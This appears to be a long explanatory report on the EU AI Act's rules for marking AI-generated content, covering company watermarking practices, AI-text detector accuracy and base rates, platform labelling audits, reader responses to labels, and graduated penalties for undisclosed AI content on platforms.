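Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Separately, people and organisations that use these systems to publish must tell readers about deepfakes and about AI-generated text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the duty for text does not apply if a person has genuinely reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Stan (2026) observes in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that a novel written by AI needs no label.

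The marking duty exempts systems that only help with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Information Age reports another exception for very short text, which fits the statistics above.

Providers whose systems were on the EU market before August had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that a later regulation added this grace period. Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer qualified for it. Models released after 2 August had to mark their output from the first day.

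The Act leaves the choice of method open. A study for the European Commission (2026) spells out five tests for marks in text:

- effectiveness, or how well a technique tells AI text from human text
- robustness, or how well the mark survives editing
- reliability across different kinds of text, including how hard the mark is to forge
- accessibility, or how easily people can check for the mark and understand the result
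- interoperability, or whether one detection system could work for every provider

The Commission's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, turns the duties into practical steps. It is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The Code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing the means of detection. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it does not set up independent audits, a common test for detectors or a shared place to run them.

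It is less clear how widely the detectors must be available. The software engineer Goedecke reads the Code's second commitment as eventually requiring a free service for every EU citizen, while Anthropic describes its commitments as covering eligible organisations.

The three best-known companies have made different choices:

| | Text | Images and other files | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
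| Anthropic | Its version of SynthID-Text, on by default worldwide | Signed C2PA records | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | textGrain, by default for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, optional for developers elsewhere | C2PA records and SynthID on images, SynthID on audio | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 | SynthID | No public check for pasted text |

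Anthropic marks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit the marks to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that support watermarks, now including several from before August. For six of these older models, the mark may fail if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes its most likely word, so the watermark key can't affect the choice.

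OpenAI was more cautious. Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* (2026) reported on 5 October that the company planned to do this in the EU, and attributed the plan to the new transparency rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The company also promised to watermark output from Codex, its coding tool, although watermarks are hardest to detect in code.

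Google started watermarking long before the law required it and has published the method and an open-source version. Outsiders can't use the published code to check Gemini's text because it doesn't include Gemini's key. The editing company Vappingo notes that Google's public checker takes images, video and audio but not pasted text. Meta also uses C2PA records, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Who can do the monitoring

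Ostrom's principle fits files reasonably well. Checking a C2PA signature requires only a public key, so a newspaper, a platform or a reader can do it without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer free web tools for checking. Whether ordinary readers see the results depends on the platforms, but nobody bars them from checking files themselves.

For text, the same key usually makes the mark and detects it. Anyone with the key can also forge the mark, so companies have good reason to keep it secret. Checking a text then requires the company's help, which companies limit. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use Anthropic's detector. OpenAI judges applications case by case. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that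 Aaronson was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools.

The volunteers who remove AI text from Wikipedia are the information environment's closest equivalent to the farmer waiting next in line. They check more text for signs of AI than almost anyone, and they apply their own community's standard. It is unclear whether an individual volunteer counts as an eligible organisation, so for now they still search for stock phrases. Claude's text has a capable monitor, but it answers to Anthropic. In the 2010 review of commons cases, success was more closely linked with having monitors who answered to the users than with simply having monitors.

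Nemecek and colleagues point out that someone wrongly accused because of a detector's result can challenge it only through the company that produced it, since that company sets the threshold, decides who may run the test and handles complaints. They want companies to publish their detectors' error rates and give people a way to dispute results that doesn't run through the company alone.

The companies have reasons for caution beyond self-interest. OpenAI cites the risk of missed marks and false alarms. An open detector would also help people who want to remove a mark, since they could keep editing a passage until the detector found nothing. One technical answer, described in research papers, is a watermark with two keys, like a C2PA signature. Anyone could verify it with the public key, but only the company could produce it. A company could also give accredited outsiders the detector's score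 instead of a yes or no, which Nemecek and colleagues think would cost little.

Even if every company opened its detector, a reader would have to try them all, because each one finds only its own company's mark. If 20 detectors each independently flag 1 percent of human-written passages by mistake, about 18 percent of such passages will be flagged by at least one (1 − 0.99^20). To keep the overall rate at 1 percent, each detector's rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, and each would then need longer passages. A single shared detector would be much easier to use, but it would have the same problem because it would still have to check for every company's mark.

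A missing mark is only weak evidence that a text was written without AI. Suppose that half the passages an editor sees are AI-written and that one company's models wrote a quarter of those. The company's detector catches 80 percent of its own text and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. If the detector finds a mark, the chance that the passage is AI-written is about 95 percent. If it finds none, the chance falls only from 50 to 44 percent. The text might come from another company's model, an older model or a model running on somebody's own computer, or a person might have reworded it. OpenAI also warns that marks vary by product, export path and file type.

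Marking also raises the kind of collective problem that Ostrom studied, here among the companies. Every company might be better off if readers could trust what they read, but the first to mark its text risks losing customers. OpenAI built a text watermark before 2024 and decided against releasing it. Willison (2024) quotes a survey in which nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The usual remedy is a law that binds all the companies, and it has worked in part. The large companies now mark text in Europe, but OpenAI does so by default only there, while Anthropic does so everywhere. In August, the business press reported that some Claude users were cancelling their subscriptions over the watermark, and a tool advertised as removing it collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although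 nobody had shown that it worked.

### The dispute over proofread text

Many of the people who objected in August had used Claude to tidy up their own writing, not to pass off AI writing as theirs. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gave the example of press officers who might add an AI signature to a release that a person drafted by using Claude to clean it up or translate it. Stan argues that Anthropic's practice conflicts with the law. The Act exempts grammar correction, but a watermark that works inside the model doesn't distinguish a complete draft from a corrected comma. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) also criticizes the result of the EU's rules.

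Anthropic replies that a watermark can only attach to words that Claude chooses. The arithmetic of Aaronson's rule supports this for real proofreading. Suppose Claude corrects a 400-word press release and makes 12 small changes, each a choice between two equally good words. Together they add about 6 to a total that varies by 20 in either direction by chance, which is too little for a detector to notice. If the user asks for a smoother version and Claude makes 200 such choices, they add about 100, which a detector would find easily, but by then the text is no longer simply the person's own.

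Translation is a harder case. When Claude translates an essay, it chooses every word, so the result carries a full watermark even though the argument, evidence and structure are the author's. This most affects people who write in a second language. OpenAI cited the same concern in 2024 as one reason for not releasing its watermark. The evidence that detectors are unfair to these writers comes from software that judges style, which watermark detectors don't do. But if these writers rely on AI more than others do, more of their text will be marked, however accurate the detector is.

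According to Anthropic, a positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some point, but it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A teacher or employer might still treat a positive result as proof that Claude wrote it. Nobody outside the company can yet measure how often people's own text gets flagged after an edit, because that requires access to the detector. Anthropic could switch the watermark off for editing requests, but then it would have to decide what counts as editing, and a request to "polish this" can mean anything from fixing two commas to rewriting the whole piece.

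Other critics object to the method itself. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool must not give up "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. Measurements give this worry little support. Google compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Google ran that test itself, but Nemecek and colleagues found much the same in theirs. An AI judge preferred marked prose about as often as unmarked prose, in 50.1 percent of cases on one model and 51.5 percent on the other. On one model, rerunning the prompt without a watermark changed the prose more than adding the watermark did.

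The results for code were less clear. One model wrote correct programs as often with the watermark as without it, while the other's success rate fell from 63.8 to 60.7 percent. Neither result settles how the watermark affects Claude's output, since Anthropic hasn't published matched samples with and without it. The Daring Fireball objection is also partly one of principle, which no measurement can answer. A writer may reasonably want a tool that chooses every word to serve the reader, even if other words would have been just as good.

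### Privacy

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, has warned for years that provenance systems could endanger the people who use them. A record of who filmed a police beating, where and when, can help a court, but it can also help the police identify the person who filmed it. If that person removes the record to stay safe, viewers may distrust the video without it. WITNESS therefore wants provenance records to describe how content was made without identifying who made it.

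The C2PA standard achieves much of this, since it doesn't require a name and lets people remove sensitive assertions from a record without breaking the signature. The note that Claude attaches to a file identifies Claude, not the user. But Nikon required photographers to request their camera certificates through a registered account, so the company could presumably connect a certificate to a customer even if the picture itself didn't identify them. The standard also can't stop audiences from treating a missing record as suspicious.

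People worry that text watermarks might secretly identify users. Anthropic says that nothing in its mark or key can reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI says its detector reports only whether it found a mark. These assurances depend on the companies' choices, because watermarks can be designed to identify users. Some published schemes hide a short message in the text, such as an account number. A company could also give each customer a separate key and trace a passage by trying every key.

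A company can identify the right key even among very many. Suppose a passage has 200 words, and the model chose each one from two equally likely options. Under Aaronson's rule, the right key gives a total of about 300, while a wrong key reaches 300 only about three or four times in ten billion. A company with a million customers would therefore almost never accuse the wrong one. Ordinary prose has fewer free choices, so the passage would have to be longer, but a long report or a leaked memo might be enough.

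No outside test can show whether a company marks text with a separate key for each customer, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, because the result looks the same as text marked with a shared key. Neither Anthropic nor users who suspect it of doing this can therefore prove their case. An auditor with access to the company's key records could find out, as auditors already do for keys in other security-critical fields, but no organisation yet has the authority to do so for watermarks.

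## From mark to label: detection, platform practice and readers' judgement

Suppose someone makes a picture with an AI model and posts it on Instagram. If the model put a mark in the file, the mark has to survive the upload, and Instagram has to look for it and show a label telling viewers that AI made or altered the picture. Viewers then have to notice the label and draw the right conclusion from it. Information can get lost at each step.

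Many AI-generated items carry no mark, because the model that made them adds none or because somebody removed it. For these, platforms and readers depend on AI detectors.

### How detectors guess

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model and record the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The usual summary is perplexity,

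exp(−(1/*n*) · Σ ln *p*)

where *n* is the number of words and the sum covers the probability *p* of each one. If the model gave every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If it gave every word a probability of one fiftieth, the perplexity is 50. Chatbots favour likely words, so their text tends to score low, and the score varies less from sentence to sentence than it does in human writing. The commercial detector GPTZero relies on both features, according to the research group Epoch AI. The weakness of the method is that some people also write in plain, predictable sentences.

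Pangram, the detector that Wiki Education used on its newcomers' articles, works differently. Its makers train a neural network on examples of human and AI writing, then retrain it on human passages that it wrongly flags. According to the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Pangram cuts a long document into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window to which it gives more than a 75 percent chance of containing AI text (NeurIPS (2026)). The document's score is the share of its windows that are flagged. A score of 100 percent therefore means that Pangram found signs of AI use throughout the document, but a person may still have written many of the words.

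A third method is to ask a chatbot. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a story it had published, and many people mocked the magazine as naive. (The author was cleared, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.) Within months, though, the best models could tell human from AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested 72 models on whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and which of them came up with its ideas. GPT-4o, the best 2024 model they single out, got both answers right for 27 percent of documents. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, got both right for 91 percent.

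### The best tests

Epoch AI compared three commercial detectors in June 2026, using human and AI passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and dated from before 2022. Three AI models wrote the AI passages in two ways. For one set, they had only a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. For the other, they read five passages by one of the 99 authors and had to imitate that author's style.

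| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI text from a short prompt, caught | 297 of 297 | 295 of 297 | 296 of 297 |
| AI imitating a fiction writer, caught | 98 of 99 | 97 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| AI imitating a blogger, caught | 95 of 99 | 93 of 99 | 80 of 99 |
| AI imitating a scientist, caught | 74 of 99 | 75 of 99 | 70 of 99 |

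No errors in 495 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (roughly 3/495). Desai and colleagues had a much larger English sample of 9,687 human documents. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, while each caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the general-purpose models matched Pangram in the comparison. An earlier independent test, Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), used about 2,000 human passages, from novels to résumés, and AI versions of them. Pangram was the only one of the four detectors tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy.

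Detectors perform worse on text unlike the benchmarks. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 caught only 32 percent of AI-written mathematical proofs in text extracted from PDF files. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 400 benchmark texts but did not flag about 30 percent of 105 articles that the researchers suspected of being AI junk, though some of those suspicions may have been wrong.

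The detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the first group but only 392 of the second. The 10 disagreements in the first group matter because only about 9 percent of the articles American newspapers publish are AI-written. At that share, about one in five of GPTZero's flags would fall on an article that Pangram labels human.

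### The base-rate problem

A detector's accuracy on test sets isn't enough to judge how far to trust a particular flag, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made. A detector might catch 95 percent of AI items and wrongly flag 1 percent of human ones. If 10 percent of a million items were AI-made, it would flag 95,000 items correctly and 9,000 wrongly, so about 91 percent of its flags would be right. If only 1 percent were AI-made, it would flag 9,500 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so about 49 percent would be right.

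The table repeats this calculation for two real detectors. It uses the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini 4 Carbon, and Visokay and colleagues' error rates for English for the free detector they ran on web pages.

| Detector | A flag is right when 10% of items are AI-made | A flag is right when 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| The example above (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 91% | 49% |
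| Gemini 4 Carbon (97%, 0.01%) | 99.9% | 99% |
| Free detector on web pages (72%, 4.5%) | 64% | 14% |

So the base-rate problem nearly disappears if false alarms are as rare as in the best tests, but it is hard to be sure that they are. Carbon flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human. Either the flagged articles contained AI text that Pangram missed, or Carbon's real false alarm rate on new text is fifty times higher than on the benchmarks. In the second case, only 66 percent of flagged items would be AI-made if 1 percent of all items were. Nobody can check which explanation is right, because new articles can no longer be assumed to be human-written.

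A detector's false alarm rate also depends on how people read its results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on college essays from before ChatGPT. The false alarm rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI.

### Deciding what counts as AI-written

In 2026, NeurIPS required position papers to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The AI detector Pangram gave 28 percent of the 969 submissions a score of 100 percent. With that many AI papers, few flags are simple false alarms, but Pangram might also have flagged drafts that AI had only polished.

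The organisers therefore shortened the windows to about 100 words, so that a little AI text would no longer affect how a long stretch of human writing was scored. The share of papers scoring 90 percent or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent. Some of that fall came from missed AI text, since only seven of ten papers the organisers had ChatGPT write scored that high with the shorter windows. They also had AI edit passages from ten 2022 papers to different degrees, and Pangram flagged none of the proofreading and copy-editing that the rules allowed.

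Ten passages are a small sample, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a contrary result. After AI lightly edited abstracts in ways that the rules permitted, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of them. Benchmarks don't settle the matter because they define AI text differently. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used counts a text as AI prose when a model has changed 2 percent of the words. Pangram doesn't, so no detector can be right by both definitions.

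NeurIPS rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal. It requested online version histories for 123 others to show that the ideas came before the AI edits. The request moves the work of checking to the author, much as Wiki Education did when it asked writers to quote their sources, and it produces evidence that a detector can't.

One advantage of detecting AI text without watermarks is that nobody needs a company's secret key. According to Desai and colleagues, checking 1,000 documents costs about $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. A Wikipedia volunteer could afford $27, so the users of a shared resource can monitor it themselves. But the same ability can reveal who wrote a text, so a community that asks a chatbot about authorship may identify an anonymous person without meaning to. Given only the text, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous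 reviews from a 2020 conference and the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments.

Much less is known about the accuracy of detectors for pictures and video. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of these detectors.

### Marked pictures that arrive without a label

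Platforms should do much better on marked content, since they only have to read the mark. In autumn 2025 Indicator tested this by posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

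Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

The results show that information about a picture's origin is lost at several stages. Meta did not seem to add signed records to pictures made on its meta.ai site, although it helps to run the group behind the standard. More information is lost during upload, since the result changed with the device used. Platforms also fail to recognise some marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, whereas other platforms missed some Meta images that Instagram recognised. Finally, Andy Parsons of Adobe, who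 works on the standard, told Indicator that many platforms read signed records but sometimes use them only internally, so users do not see them.

Indicator's test was easy, because it used well-known tools and did nothing to hide the marks. AI Forensics looked at AI images already in search results. TikTok had labelled about half of those on its platform. Instagram had labelled 3 of 13, a sample too small to support a percentage. On TikTok, more than 80 percent of the content with AI images came from accounts that specialise in producing it automatically, so a platform could label much of it by account instead of judging each post.

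### Labels that depend on the uploader

For unmarked items, platforms rely mainly on uploaders to declare their use of AI. YouTube has asked for this since 2024. Since May 2026, it has added labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared, according to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). It also moved the label for such videos to just below the player, or onto the video itself for Shorts.

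Creators who think YouTube has made a mistake can change the label themselves, unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or carries a signed record that AI made all of it. This lets them correct false alarms quickly. The market research firm YPulse reported in August 2026 that creators who avoid AI were upset about wrong labels on their work. But someone who wants to deceive viewers can remove a correct label in the same way. Only labels based on marks or on YouTube's own records stay in place against the uploader's wishes, so automatic detection mainly helps with people who forgot to declare their use of AI.

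Meta requires uploaders to declare photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not images. When a signal in the file shows that AI edited an image rather than created it, Meta puts that information in a menu rather than on the post. This keeps labels off holiday photos in which AI adjusted the colours, but it also keeps a label off a photo in which AI added a stranger to a crime scene, if the software recorded both edits in the same way. Instagram has been testing a voluntary tag for creators who use AI, but EMARKETER expects it to have little effect unless Instagram makes it compulsory.

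Meta began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024, after its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, recommended labels over removal. The fullest counts it has published, in *Labeling AI Content* (2025), cover 29 days in October 2024. Instagram users saw labels on more than 330 million items, over a trillion times in all, and clicked on them or took some other action about 60 million times, or about 6 actions per 100,000 views. The figure on Facebook was about 7. A viewer can read the words "AI info" without clicking, so the low rate doesn't prove that people ignore labels. More importantly, the counts leave out AI items that had no label, so they don't show how well the system works.

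Political advertisers have a reason to leave out AI disclosures, and they often do. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks election advertising, found 220 videos made at least partly with AI in the American midterm campaigns up to 11 October 2026. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent carried no disclosure. The true share is probably higher, because the project finds some of the ads by searching for AI disclaimers, which undisclosed ads lack. One advertisement for Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas, showed an AI version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. Several states have laws on AI in political advertising, but *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that they have not stopped campaigns from leaving out the disclosure.

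### What readers do with a label

Labels are meant to tell readers who or what made an item, but readers use them to decide whether to believe it.

In experiments, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. As *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises the results, an AI label lowered trust in headlines even when they were true or a person had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that AI had written the whole text. The drop in trust was about a third as large as when a headline was labelled "false".

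Suppose a label makes readers reject one in ten of the headlines they would otherwise have believed, whether true or false. If 90 of 100 labelled headlines are true, a reader who would have believed them all avoids one false belief and loses nine true ones. The label improves readers' judgement only if AI items are false much more often than one in ten. Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that false statements on new websites increased with the amount of AI text.

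*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested the same effect on a random sample of British adults, which gives better evidence than the volunteer panels used in most earlier work. Half the participants saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Some older studies had found no effect on credibility.

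Labels seem to do even less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing. The message changed minds about equally in all three groups. The difference is probably because readers have to take a headline's facts on trust but can judge an argument for themselves.

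People correctly take the label "AI generated" to describe how something was made, but they take "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that someone is trying to mislead them. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of this research, reports that labels about origin and labels about harm both reduced belief in misleading posts. Origin labels alone did little to reduce people's desire to engage with the posts, and harm warnings were better at discouraging sharing. But a platform can apply "AI generated" by reading a mark, while "misleading" requires somebody to check the claim, and checkers' time is scarce.

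### Doubt about everything else

Labels also affect the items that don't have them. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI images made people less willing to believe false claims illustrated with such images, as intended. The labels also made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants apparently used the label as a test of truth.

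A missing label deserves much less trust than that. If 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those, roughly the rate in Indicator's first audit, an unlabelled picture still has about a 14 percent chance of being AI-made, down from 20 percent without labelling. If 5 of the 20 are meant to deceive and their makers have removed the marks, all the labels go to harmless pictures. Deceptive pictures then make up 5.4 percent of the unlabelled ones, compared with 5 percent of the whole feed, so a missing label gives readers no reason to be less wary of deception.

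Warnings from fact-checkers have the same side effect. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate. Marking some true headlines as verified removed the effect, because readers no longer took a missing warning to mean that someone had checked the headline.

The opposite mistake is to doubt genuine evidence, and the liar's dividend is the benefit people gain by exploiting that doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals along with invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. These false claims worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.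 The experiments date from before convincing AI video was easy to make, so video may protect the public less well now. Travis Ridout, who helps to run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters are tempted to decide "I'm not going to believe anything."

Labels give only weak protection against this. A politician who faces a genuine recording can point out that platforms miss most AI videos, so a missing label does not prove the recording is real. Wrong labels are worse. If a platform mislabels one in a thousand genuine videos as AI, then for every million genuine videos, the people shown in a thousand of them can cite the platform's own label to dismiss the footage.

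Labelling therefore restores the signal for items that carry a label based on a mark, but it moves the doubt to everything else. Signing genuine material could leave fewer items in doubt, but only where nearly everyone signs. Suppose a picture attributed to a certain newspaper is equally likely to be genuine or forged. If the newspaper signs 99 percent of its photographs, an unsigned picture is about 99 percent likely to be forged. If the picture is instead attributed to a bystander, and only 1 percent of bystanders sign, the odds for an unsigned picture stay about even. Signing would help the newspaper's readers, but it would not make the bystander, who may have the only pictures of the event, easier to believe.

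## Graduated sanctions on commercial platforms

Platforms that rely on uploaders to declare AI use must decide how to treat those who don't. Ostrom's fifth principle is to start with a small penalty and increase it with each breach. A first offender may have misunderstood the rule or been in difficulty, and a small penalty lets them know that others noticed without antagonising them. It also shows everyone else that cheats get caught, so people who obey the rule feel less foolish. Repeat offenders face larger penalties because their excuses are harder to believe.

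Graduated sanctions depend on recognising repeat offenders. In Valencia, a right to water goes with a plot of land, so a farmer who has been fined can't return under a new identity, but a sanctioned Instagram user can open a new account in a few minutes.

### Seven rules from 2026

Until December 2026, Meta told users on its help page only that there "may be penalties" for leaving out a required AI label. On 2 December the company extended the requirement from video and audio to photorealistic images and spelled out the penalties. Harrison Dupré (2026) describes the steps in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. When Meta detects an unlabelled item on Instagram or Facebook, it tells the creator that it has limited the item's reach. The creator can then declare the AI use, which makes the item eligible for recommendation again, or ask for a review. Meta stops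 recommending repeat offenders to new accounts.

According to *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* (Faisal, 2026), Instagram stops recommending a post penalised for lacking an AI label to non-followers, but followers can still see it. A repeat offender can lose recommendations for the whole profile, including posts that needed no label. Cartoons and lightly edited photographs are exempt.

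This is the closest any large platform has come to Ostrom's principle. The first penalty affects a single post, the offender can undo it in a moment, and it gets worse only with repetition. Other rules from the same year look quite different:

| Rule | What it covers | Penalty | What disclosure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook posts (December) | Realistic AI images, video and audio without a label | The post loses recommendations, then the whole profile | Keeps or restores reach |
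| Instagram profiles (August) | Unlabelled profiles of an AI-generated person | The profile loses recommendations | Keeps or restores reach |
| Meta's advertisements (June) | Advertisements made or edited with AI | Rejection, then suspension of the account | Meta adds the label itself |
| Spotify's AI Personas (August) | Artists whose public identity is a photorealistic AI invention | Exclusion from recommendations | Reach falls either way |
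| Spotify's spam rules | Mass uploads and other low-effort tracks | A tag and exclusion from recommendations, or removal | Nothing |
| Snapchat's Spotlight feed (August) | Videos made entirely by AI | Exclusion from recommendations | Nothing |
| YouTube's "inauthentic content" policy | Mass-produced videos with no human creative input | Loss of advertising income, or deletion of the channel | Nothing |

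*Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) is the source for the entries on Snapchat, YouTube and Meta's advertisements. YouTube's penalties can include deleting a channel. Earlier in the year it deleted 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers, and in July it clarified which AI-assisted videos can still earn advertising money.

Spotify penalizes more serious spam more heavily. An executive quoted by Tubefilter (2026) said the company tags low-effort tracks, drops them from recommendations, and deletes them if they are "egregious spam". Snapchat's rule has no graduated penalties. It is better understood as defining what the Spotlight feed is for, since a video that Spotlight won't recommend may break no other rule.

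### Honesty on Instagram and on Spotify

Instagram and Spotify both want people to know when a performer is AI-generated, but they give the performer's owner opposite incentives to disclose it. Instagram promises not to change the distribution of profiles that add the "AI-generated profile" label, and it stops recommending AI-generated profiles it catches without one. The owner can have recommendations restored by adding the label or winning an appeal, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*.

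Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations by default, whether the artist disclosed the persona or Spotify's reviewers identified it. Listeners who follow such an artist may still get the music in their recommendations. The only difference is the badge, which, according to Spotify's help page, reads "AI Persona" for artists who disclose and "Likely AI Persona" for those the reviewers identify.

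Suppose an invented singer earns $5 a day, $4 of it from recommendations, and the platform has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing that the singer isn't real. Detection then takes 20 days on average. On Spotify, an owner who discloses this from the start earns $1 a day. One who doesn't earns $5 a day until Spotify notices and $1 a day afterwards, gaining about $80 by hiding it. On Instagram, an owner who discloses still earns $5 a day, so hiding it gains nothing.

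That holds only if viewers don't mind the label, and Instagram introduced it because they do. If a tenth of the audience leaves on seeing the label, an honest owner earns 4.50 dollars a day. An owner who leaves the label off earns 5 until caught, then adds it and earns 4.50 from then on, ending up about 10 dollars ahead. Because adding the label cancels the penalty, an owner who doesn't care about honesty does better to wait for the notice. The December rule on posts corrects this by treating repeat offenders more harshly.

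Spotify could give artists a reason to disclose AI singers without recommending any of them, as long as it treated undeclared ones worse than declared ones. For instance, it could withhold royalties earned before detection. Spotify also lets artists state how they used AI in making a song. Its announcement attaches no loss of reach to these "AI credits", and artists submit tens of thousands a day. This suggests that musicians may disclose AI use when they have little to lose, though nobody outside the company knows how many AI-assisted songs arrive without credits.

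### The price of a new account

Losing an account hurts only if it is hard to replace. Take an account that earns *e* dollars a day and has a chance *q* of removal each day. It lasts 1/*q* days on average and earns *e*/*q* in its life. With *e* = 5 and *q* = 0.05, it lasts 20 days and earns about 100 dollars. If a replacement costs *c*, an operator who opens a new account after every removal makes, on average,

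*e* − *qc*

dollars a day. This is positive whenever *c* is less than *e*/*q*, so removal deters this operator only if a new account costs more than 100 dollars. If it costs 2 dollars, the operator makes 4.90 dollars a day, and removals take away only 2 percent of the earnings.

Better detection can still leave these accounts profitable. If the platform removes half of them every day, the operator still makes 4 dollars a day, and if it removes every account at the end of its first day, the operator still makes 3 dollars. When a new account costs less than it earns in a day, the platform has to act before the account earns anything or make new accounts more expensive.

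*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a large community whose members meet at random and can treat each other well or cheat. Anyone can drop a bad reputation by taking a new name, so a newcomer may be an old cheat. The community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established members for a while. A cheat who changes names then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick proved that, when people sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation. Honest newcomers receive the same bad treatment.

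YouTube has long worked this way by requiring new channels to attract a minimum audience before they can share in advertising income. In the example above, suppose a new account earns nothing for its first 30 days. A dishonest account has a 21 percent chance of lasting that long (0.95^30), so its expected lifetime earnings drop from 100 dollars to about 21. An honest newcomer who would have earned 5 dollars a day loses 150 dollars.

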